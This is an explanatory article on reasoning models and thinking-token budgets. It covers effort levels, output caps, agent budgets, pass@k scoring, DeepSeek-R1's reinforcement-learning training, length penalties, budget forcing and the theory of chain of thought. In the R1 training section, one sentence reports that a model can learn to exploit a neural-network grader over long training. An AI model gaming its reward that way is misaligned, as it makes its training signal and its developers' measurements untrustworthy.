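# Reasoning models and thinking-token budgets: how they change what frontier AI can solve and what tests measure

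## What are reasoning models, and what limits how long they think?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it gives its final answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and by late 2026 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all work this way. Users and testers can adjust how much of this work a model does. More work often improves the answer, and too tight a limit can stop the model before it answers. A reasoning model's test score therefore depends on both the model and the limits it ran under.

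### One request, from prompt to answer

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of these steps, and each one uses computation.

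Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives an example question: are there infinitely many prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? A developer sends this text, called the prompt, through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. An ordinary language model would start its answer immediately, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in words and symbols. It might suppose that only finitely many such primes exist, multiply them all together, multiply the result by 4 and subtract 1. The new number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so at least one of its prime factors must too, and that factor cannot be one of the original primes. The model may also start on an approach that fails, and drop it. Then it writes the visible answer, with all of the earlier work available as input.

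Ordinary models also write chains of thought if the prompt asks for them, but reasoning models go through training that rewards writing them. The next section covers that training.

The tokens in a model's chain of thought are called reasoning tokens, or thinking tokens in most vendors' manuals. "Thinking" here means only writing these tokens, and extended thinking is the mode in which a model writes them. Users rarely see them. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning, while Anthropic and Google return a summary at most. All three companies bill for the full hidden text at the price of output. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens. Of the output tokens, 312 were thinking, so the customer saw about a tenth of the output they were billed for.

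Reasoning can be split into several blocks. Much current work uses agents, which are models running in a loop with tools. The model issues a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. Recent OpenAI and Anthropic models can reason between these tool calls as well as before the first one.

### What steers the length, and what cuts it off

People use "budget" for several different limits. Some are included in the model's input, so the model can adjust its work to fit them. Others are enforced by the surrounding software, which ends the run when the limit is reached.

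| Limit | What it covers | Does the model receive it? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | How much to think, as a named setting | Yes | There is no fixed number to reach |
| Thinking budget | Reasoning tokens in one call | Yes, as a target | The model may stop short of it or overrun |
| Output cap | All tokens generated in one call | No | The software cuts the response off |
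| Context window | Input, reasoning and answer together | Varies by model | The software cuts the response off |
| Total budget | All tokens in an agent's attempt at a task | Only if the developer passes it on | Advisory or a hard stop, depending on the set-up |
| Turn limit | Rounds of the agent's loop | Only if the instructions mention it | The loop stops |
| Time limit | Minutes or hours on the clock | Only if the instructions mention it | The run stops |

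Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, so the model processes it along with the question. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher level. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, also makes fewer tool calls at low effort and words them more tersely. A tester who lowers the effort level on an agent task therefore changes how the agent works as well as how long it reasons.

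Anthropic treats a thinking budget as a target too, even though a number looks more exact. Its software likewise writes the number into the prompt. Google warns that its models may go over or under the budget, depending on the prompt.

The output cap works differently. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes it as a hard cutoff that the infrastructure enforces, with no effect on how the model plans its reasoning. The model starts the prime-number proof the same way whether the cap is 2,000 tokens or 60,000, but with the lower cap the software may stop it halfway. Because the reasoning comes first, the response is then missing its answer. OpenAI cautions developers that a response can run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and that they will still pay for it. This is called truncation, and a test that marks truncated responses as wrong can badly understate what a model can do.

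The context window is the most text a model can work with at once. In Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's model for long reasoning, input, thinking and output share a window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is in AI Gateway* (2026), a release note from ngrok, which sells access to other firms' models. A window this size rarely limits a single question, but a long session can fill it. Anthropic counts thinking tokens towards the window, and its recent models keep the reasoning from earlier turns there by default, which leaves less room for new reasoning.

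Anthropic's API reports which limit ended a response. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate codes for a response that reached the output cap, one that filled the context window, and a tool loop that hit its iteration limit. A tester who records these codes can tell an unfinished attempt from a wrong one.

For agents, the most important limit is usually the total budget, which is the number of tokens, including input, that the agent may use on one attempt at a task. Anthropic offers a version of this as a trial feature. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace its work and finish before they run out. The countdown is advisory, so the model may overrun it to complete an action that would be worse to interrupt. The enforced limit is still the output cap on each call.

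Anthropic's worked example also shows that the token count for the same work depends on whether resent text is included. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a code repository for security flaws in three calls. It generates 5,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and reads a total of 4,000 tokens of tool results between calls, so the countdown falls by 19,000. But each call sends the whole conversation again, so the developer's software transmits about 20,800 tokens of input over the three calls. With the 15,000 generated tokens, the total is nearly 36,000. The gap between the two counts widens in longer runs because each call resends a longer history. Two testers who both report "a budget of 100,000 tokens" may therefore have allowed very different amounts of work if they counted tokens differently.

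The software that runs the agent sets turn limits and time limits. A turn limit caps the number of rounds of the loop, regardless of how much the model writes in each. How many tokens fit within a time limit depends partly on hardware, because the same model generates fewer tokens per hour on a slow or busy server.

### The controls in late 2026

All three companies now steer reasoning mainly through named levels, and Anthropic and Google have both moved away from numbers to get there.

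OpenAI has seven effort levels: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model supports only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI suggests for most reasoning work, does not support "none", so this setting cannot turn its reasoning off. Within a level, a model still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a pro mode, which puts more model work into each answer, all billed at the model's normal rates. Users choose the effort level separately and can run pro mode at medium effort, for example, so a result labelled "pro" still needs its effort level stated. OpenAI says the reasoning for a single response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It advises developers who are new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, then adjust once they know what their own prompts need.

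Anthropic originally had developers set a fixed thinking budget through a setting called budget_tokens. The minimum was 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic recommended starting with 16,000 or more for complex tasks. It has since marked the setting as outdated on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and models from the 4.7 generation onwards reject it. Its replacement is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether to think and for how long on each request, guided by an effort level of low, medium, high, xhigh or max. Claude thought on every request with a fixed budget, but at the lower effort levels it may now skip thinking on easy ones. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, the manual for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, says the adaptive mode is reliably better than a fixed budget but gives no figures.

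Google made the same change with Gemini 3, replacing the thinking-token budget of its Gemini 2.5 models with a "thinking level" (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). The budget for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be anything from 128 to 32,768 tokens. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". Gemini 4 Carbon offers low, medium and high levels, with medium as the default. Google also sells different amounts of thinking as different products. Real Python's *Gemini 4 Carbon Explained* sums up Carbon as its sibling model Argon with more thinking, at the same price per token.

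The levels can differ greatly in how many thinking tokens they use. ngrok gave Carbon a short, buggy program five times at each level. The model used no thinking tokens at low, between 222 and 485 at medium, and between 2,723 and 3,545 at high. It found the bug in all 15 runs, though an answer at the high level cost about 28 times as much as one at the low level. This shows that a model may use thousands of thinking tokens on a question it can answer with none, but a single easy bug can't show how much the high setting helps on a hard problem.

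The same named effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, which makes models harder to compare. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns of this and advises developers to test the levels again after an upgrade. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 at low effort scored close to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at higher levels. Fable 5.2 gets most of its gain from effort by the default level, high. Anthropic recommends max mainly for measuring the best the model can do and for rare tasks where time and cost do not matter.

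Default settings also change between model versions. According to Anthropic, requests that don't specify an effort level run at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. The change was larger between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. A request with no thinking setting ran without thinking on Sonnet 4.6, but AWS cautions that the same request triggers thinking on Sonnet 5. A tester who compared the two Sonnet models on their default settings would therefore have had reasoning turned on for only one of them.

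When the move to levels happened, testers also lost a way to roughly set the amount of reasoning. They can't ask a current Claude model for 10,000 thinking tokens. The only exact limit left for a single call is the output cap, and the model can't adjust its reasoning to fit it.

### One long attempt or many short ones

All of these limits govern test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. There are two basic ways to use more of it. In serial scaling, the model writes more reasoning in a single attempt, and each step can build on the earlier ones. In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts at the same task. These can run at the same time, so the user need not wait longer, but they cannot build on one another. Parallel scaling also needs a way to choose among the results, such as automated tests for a computer program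 or a majority vote for a question with a short answer.

Pass@1 is the success rate with a single attempt per task, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For example, a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

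Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a test on any attempt, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first model's score rises to about 94% and the second's stays at 50%.

In practice testers often run more attempts than k and calculate the score from all of them, which makes it less subject to luck. With n attempts at a task, c of them correct, the estimate is

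$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all wrong. If two of ten attempts at a task are correct, for example, its pass@5 is 78%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Pass@k counts a correct attempt even when the user couldn't identify it. It therefore measures what a model is able to solve, which can be much more than a user gets in practice.

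Mean@k is the average success rate over k attempts at each task. It estimates the same quantity as pass@1, but with less noise. That matters on short tests, since one lucky answer on a test with 15 questions raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

### The tests that appear most often

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The evidence on reasoning models comes largely from these:

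- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school competition paper of 15 problems, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily settle them.
- **GSM8K** consists of about 8,500 word problems in grade-school arithmetic.
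- **FrontierMath** has several hundred original problems, from advanced undergraduate level up to research mathematics, with answers that a program can check.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 questions by experts in more than a hundred subjects.
- **Terminal-Bench** gives an agent jobs to do by typing commands into a computer, such as building a piece of software or setting up a server.
- **SWE-Bench Pro** asks an agent to make substantial changes to real codebases, and runs automated tests on the result.
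- **HealthBench** contains 5,000 conversations about health, in which a grading model marks the replies against criteria that physicians wrote.
- **ARC-AGI** is a series of puzzles in which the solver works out an unstated rule, at first from a few examples on coloured grids and, in the third version, by playing small games that come without instructions.

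## How do models learn to think longer, and to stop?

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. Nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model. Answers tend to grow longer during this training even when the reward doesn't depend on length, so developers also need ways to teach a model when to stop.

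The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning. R1 had extra training stages, mostly to make its reasoning readable.

### Rewarding correct answers

One training step of R1-Zero went like this:

1. The training software picked 32 questions in subjects such as maths, coding and logic.
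2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The software chose tokens with some randomness, so the answers differed. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.
3. A program checked every answer. In maths it compared the final result with the known one, and in coding it ran tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a separate reward for using the tags properly.
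4. The software adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Tokens in the better answers to a question became more probable, and tokens in the worse ones less probable.

The checker scores only the final answer and the format. The reasoning in between earns no reward by itself (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade these problems, because a model can find ways to exploit such a grader over a long training run.

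The method that DeepSeek used in step 4 is called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the average for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and ignoring the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it answers correctly only some of the time.

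R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. Over the same period, its responses lengthened steadily to thousands of tokens. It also wrote "wait" far more often as it went back over earlier steps in its reasoning.

DeepSeek capped outputs at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the cap. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, which suggests the old cap had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

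R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training by having the model imitate a few thousand readable examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then used reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, only two points above R1-Zero, so the extra stages added little in competition maths. A later section covers researchers' disagreement about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out existing ones.

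### Why answers get longer

A reward based only on correctness can still favour long answers. Suppose that eight of the 16 answers above are short, and the other eight are long because the model checked its work in them. One short answer and three long ones are correct. The advantages of the short answers add up to about −2.3, and those of the long answers to +2.3. The update therefore makes checking more likely, and the next batch of answers will tend to be longer. If the short answers had done better, the same reward would have shortened the model's reasoning.

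*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth in length has a less useful cause. The usual GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then pushes down each of its tokens by 0.00058 if it has 1,000 tokens, but by only 0.000058 if it has 10,000. Because the penalty per token is smaller for long wrong answers, the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, short ones get the stronger push per token.

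Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each formula. In both cases, responses grew as the reward rose. With the original formula, they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. The corrected formula limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems. The division by length therefore seems to explain only some of the growth. How much it contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's responses is also unclear, because the formula printed in Guo and colleagues' paper doesn't include it.

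In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They point out that a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so the division alone doesn't determine whether the formula favors longer or shorter answers. They focus instead on the token that ends a response. When an answer is wrong, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including the ending token, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing.

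To test the effect of wrong answers, researchers trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. They used PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, and every attempt received a reward of −0.5. The responses still grew longer as training reduced the loss, the quantity it aims to minimise. Better reasoning can't explain the longer responses, since no attempt was rewarded for being correct.

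The two groups disagree about the mechanism, but both conclude that wrong answers increase length and correct ones reduce it. A separate experiment in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports this, since a model that learned from both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned from correct answers alone. The difficulty of the training problems therefore matters. On hard problems most attempts fail, and length tends to rise until the model can solve most of those problems, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025).

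Fatemi and colleagues use this to shorten answers. After training a model on hard problems, they add a second phase on a few problems that the model can already solve at least occasionally. Its reasoning becomes much shorter, with accuracy the same or better, even though the reward doesn't penalize length.

They also report that correct answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. One of the small models they tested averaged 7,462 tokens on correct AIME answers and 14,269 on incorrect ones. This is weaker evidence that brevity helps, because harder problems lead to both longer attempts and more mistakes.

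Other details of training can limit the length of responses. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. PPO usually applies this penalty to each token, so the total is larger for a long answer, and DeepSeek gives this as a possible reason why responses don't get longer under PPO. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) counteracted the penalty with an extra reward for length, and the model wrote longer and more detailed reasoning.

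### Length penalties and training caps

The most direct way to limit length is to subtract something from the reward of a long answer. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this only near the output cap. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested a version in which the penalty grows from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, the reward for an answer of length $L$ is

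$$R=c-\max\left(0,\ \frac{L-7680}{512}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Two correct answers to the same question can get different rewards if one is 3,000 tokens long and the other is 8,000. The short one ends well before the penalty starts, so it gets a reward of 1. The long one runs 320 tokens into the 512-token penalty zone, so it loses 320/512 = 0.625 and gets 0.375. If these were the only two answers in the group, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and the update would make the long answer less likely even though it is correct. Without the penalty, both would get 1, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

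This penalty trains a model to finish before the cap, but it doesn't encourage brevity below 7,680 tokens. A developer could instead subtract from the reward for every token, say 0.05 per thousand. The two answers would then receive 0.85 and 0.60. But a correct answer of 20,000 tokens would receive nothing, about the same as an instant wrong guess, so a per-token penalty that suits easy problems can discourage the model from working on hard ones.

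A cap can also shorten reasoning without any explicit penalty. In ordinary GRPO training, an answer that reaches the cap unfinished earns zero, however promising it was. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. They then compared it with the version they had started from, on AIME problems:

| | Before this training | After this training |
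|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a 4,000-token limit | Baseline | 34.8 points higher |
| Accuracy with a 64,000-token limit | Baseline | 30.2 points lower |
| Average length with the 64,000-token limit | 27,320 tokens | 4,970 tokens |

The trained model had learned to finish in about 5,000 tokens and made little use of a larger allowance. A tester who used only the 4,000-token limit would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss. Two other models showed the same pattern, though all three were far smaller than a frontier model.

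Adding the DAPO penalty to a run with an 8,000-token cap made results slightly worse. The gain at the cap fell from 41.3 points to 35.0, and the loss at 64,000 tokens grew from 22.3 points to 28.8. Training on easy grade-school problems, which rarely reach the cap, preserved more of the benefit of a large budget but produced a smaller gain at the cap.

Shorter reasoning lowers scores only slightly on some tasks. On GPQA Diamond, training with the 8,000-token cap cut the model's average output from 11,150 tokens to 4,560, and its score at the largest budget fell by 2.2 points.

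### Effort levels, and a switch for thinking

A penalty or a cap gives a model the same reasoning habit for all users. To let users choose how much the model reasons, developers train it to link different instructions with different amounts of reasoning.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, with weights anyone can download, that OpenAI trained on three effort levels. A developer selects the level with a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions before the user's message. On AIME 2025 without tools, the larger model scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Its score rose less on GPQA Diamond, from 67.1% at low effort to 80.1% at high. The model card doesn't explain how the reward differed between levels. One possibility is that OpenAI penalized length more heavily when the prompt asked for low effort.

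Imitation can also teach effort levels. The developers of K2-V2, another open model, used gpt-oss-120b to help write example answers for low, medium and high effort, then fine-tuned their model on them. Each level has its own marker at the start of the reasoning. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that reasoning lengths were fairly uniform at low and medium effort but varied widely at high effort, which may mean the model adjusts to the difficulty of the problem at the high level.

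Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a switch that turns thinking on or off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, with a flag in the prompt to show which kind of answer should follow. The examples without reasoning include an empty reasoning block, so a developer can turn thinking off by inserting an empty block at the start of the model's response. The model then goes straight to its answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models this way and that the smaller ones learned both modes from them.

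As a side effect of the mixed training, Qwen3 models can also answer from unfinished reasoning, although Alibaba never trained them to do so. Developers can therefore set a thinking budget by cutting the reasoning off at a chosen point and letting the model answer.

The switch seems to depend more on surface patterns in the training text than on the instruction itself. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B usually begins its reasoning with the word "Okay". The model scored 71.6% on AIME problems with thinking on and 21.3% with it off. When the researchers left thinking off but added "Okay" after the empty thinking block, the score rose to 55.3%. In another model, whose training examples began with "We need", the word "We" worked the same way. By combining these cues, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a middle setting without further training. On LiveCodeBench,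 a coding test, the model scored 49.7% in this setting, using an average of 2,212 tokens. It scored 65.9% using 9,931 tokens with thinking on, and 40.8% using 760 tokens with it off.

Some models decide how much to think, as Claude does with adaptive thinking. Developers can teach this through their choice of training examples. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set for R1 included reasoning for certain everyday requests, but none for a message as simple as "hello". R1 also uses fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, though DeepSeek acknowledges that the model still overthinks some simple questions. Developers can also prompt a model to adjust its own thinking. *HRBench* (2026), a test of ways to switch between thinking modes, prompts models to judge a problem's difficulty and set their own level of thinking. It also prompts one of them, Seed-OSS, to keep running notes on how many tokens it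 has used and how many remain.

### Forcing the model to stop or continue

Developers can also control the length of a model's reasoning from outside, while the model is running. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this budget forcing. They collected 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and used no reinforcement learning.

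Budget forcing can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning. When the model reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. When the model would stop too early, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After "Wait", it went through the letters again and found three.

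The gains from "Wait" were modest. Accuracy rose from 50% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 (from 15 to 17 of 30 problems) and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME score levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that a fourth "Wait" improved the model's performance and a fifth reduced it. It attributes most or all of the upward slope in the s1 results to cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the scores at small budgets.

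Zavidnyi and colleagues got a similar result with the model they had trained under a 4,000-token cap. Inserting "Wait" up to four times added more than 2,500 tokens per answer but didn't restore the performance lost to the cap. AIME accuracy was unchanged at the largest budget, and GPQA Diamond accuracy rose by only 2.7 points.

Ending the reasoning early is more dependable, and some models need it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that on some prompts, the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 reasoned until they filled the whole context window and never answered. The evaluators forced the reasoning to end after 32,000 tokens. The report suggests that the smallest models in these families may have had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since the larger ones stop far more reliably.

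### Better use of tokens, or just an earlier stop?

A prompt or a low effort level can shorten reasoning in two ways. The model might make better use of each token, or it might reason as before and stop sooner. You can't tell which happened by comparing finished answers. If a model uses 600 tokens at low effort and 5,000 at high effort, you won't know from the final scores which run was further along after 600 tokens.

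In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same number of tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they ended its reasoning and checked which answer option the model gave the highest probability. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

The researchers first gave Qwen3-14B a prompt that asked for concise reasoning and stated a token limit. Its reasoning became 12–17% shorter, but the size of the limit hardly mattered. Raising it from 512 tokens to 16,384 increased the median length on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. When they stopped runs with and without the prompt at the same point, accuracy differed by at most two percentage points, in either direction, so the prompt mostly made the model stop sooner.

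A different prompt, which asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, did somewhat better. It raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from runs that had already finished, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher in the pairs where both runs were still going, so the prompt had also improved the early reasoning. By 2,048 tokens the overall gain had shrunk to one point, which could be chance.

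Carlon and colleagues let gpt-oss models finish a low- or medium-effort run, then cut off the high-effort run at the same length. The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. To find out why, they also stopped all runs at 512 tokens. Most of the lower-effort advantage at that limit came from questions that only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent. These trained effort levels therefore work mainly by changing when the model stops reasoning and answers.

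The early answers were also often overconfident. The model gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21–36% of the finished lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2–12% of high-effort runs stopped at the same length.

The study covers only two model families, and its main tests are multiple-choice, so the results may differ for agents or long proofs. It still shows that a token limit can change the ranking of effort levels. At 512 tokens, low and medium effort beat high effort in every comparison, by 2.8 to 19 points. In OpenAI's own GPQA Diamond results, where the models could reason for much longer, high effort scored highest.

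## Why can more tokens solve harder problems?

Extra tokens help a model in two main ways. They let it work through longer series of steps where each step depends on the previous result. They also let it search, by trying an approach, noticing that it has failed and trying another.

### Longer sequences of steps

Suppose a question describes five cups in a row, lists a series of rearrangements and asks for the final order. A person would work through the list, writing down the new order after each rearrangement.

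Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes a token's values from the previous layer's values for that token and all earlier ones. A model with four layers therefore gets four rounds of processing before it picks its next token, whether the list has five rearrangements of the cups or 500. A longer list adds work within each round, but no extra rounds. Writing a token gets around this limit because the model then makes another pass through all its layers with that token as input, so it can build on a finished result. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, each pass has to apply only one rearrangement.

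*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a puzzle like this, with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote the running result after every step solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 steps. Without writing these results, a two-layer model could follow about the first 8 steps, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. The models could follow more steps than they had layers because one layer can combine several steps at once.

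Models that output only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing. They probably failed because the task was hard to learn in training, rather than because of a hard limit, since four layers could combine about 30 steps in a single pass.

### What theorists have proved

Theorists treat one pass through a transformer as a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays the same as the input grows. The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it writes:

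| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

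The results assume that numbers inside the network have about $\log n$ bits, enough to store a position in the text. The proofs for the last two rows also use small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers that use a fixed number of bits per number, as real hardware does. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates. In the proof, each token records one gate's output, and the next pass looks up the outputs it needs to compute the following gate. The construction allows a different transformer for each input length.

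These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also describe how difficulty grows with input length, so they don't give the number of tokens a given model needs for a given AIME problem. Part of the theory rests on the conjecture that P contains problems outside TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. With fixed-precision numbers, the advantage of writing steps is proven. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) names linking the theory to real trained models as a central challenge. Work such as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies whether training can find suitable weights.

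Li and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks that seem to require sequential work, including a version of the cups puzzle. Some models learned to write the intermediate results and use them. Others were trained with the same results as extra labels but couldn't write them down and build on them. The models that could write intermediate results did far better, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come only from the extra information in the training data.

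### What happens when researchers remove the reasoning

He and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for any transformer, regardless of its training. If you replace its reasoning with text that doesn't depend on that reasoning, such as a row of filler tokens, its accuracy can't exceed what a shallow circuit could achieve on the task. If the usual conjectures hold, this means it can't do better than random guessing on long lists in the 60-answer puzzle.

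Qwen3 models then attempted a version of the puzzle in words, about rotating an object. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Beyond eight, no model got more than 7.5% right. With filler in place of the reasoning, no model exceeded 3% at any length. The models therefore needed written steps for this task, but the steps didn't guarantee success, even on lists that a person with a pencil could finish in minutes.

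The same replacement lowered Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, four models' scores fell by 52 to 60 points, though they still solved 13% to 33%. The maths results are weaker evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on these problems. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar format, since these models normally answer after real reasoning rather than filler.

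Once a model finishes reasoning, it seems to have little left to work out. Shuffling the sentences in the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as deleting them all. When Qwen3-32B had to answer AIME 2024 problems from the first half of its reasoning, it got 33% right, and that half already stated the answer for 38% of the problems.

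Problems with more steps that depend on earlier ones should need more tokens, and some evidence supports this. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists proofs that, to multiply, one idealised type of transformer must write out a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), reasoning models stayed almost perfectly accurate as logic problems grew, and their reasoning lengthened in proportion. The accuracy of models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning soon fell to chance or below.

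### Trying, checking and going back

Many hard problems also involve choices that a model can't get right every time, such as which method to use for a proof, so repeated attempts can help. By the pass@k formula given earlier, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, since $1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$.

Correcting mistakes within one attempt can take far fewer steps than starting again. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 74% of the time. It gets all ten right in about 5% of attempts, so 20 full attempts, or 200 steps, give the 64% above. Now suppose the model detects every wrong step immediately and can redo it up to twice. Each step then succeeds with probability $1-0.26^3$, or about 98%. The model solves the whole problem 84% of the time, after an average of about 13 steps.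 Real models don't detect all their mistakes, so the reduction in steps is smaller in practice, but this is why it matters that reasoning models learn to go back over earlier steps.

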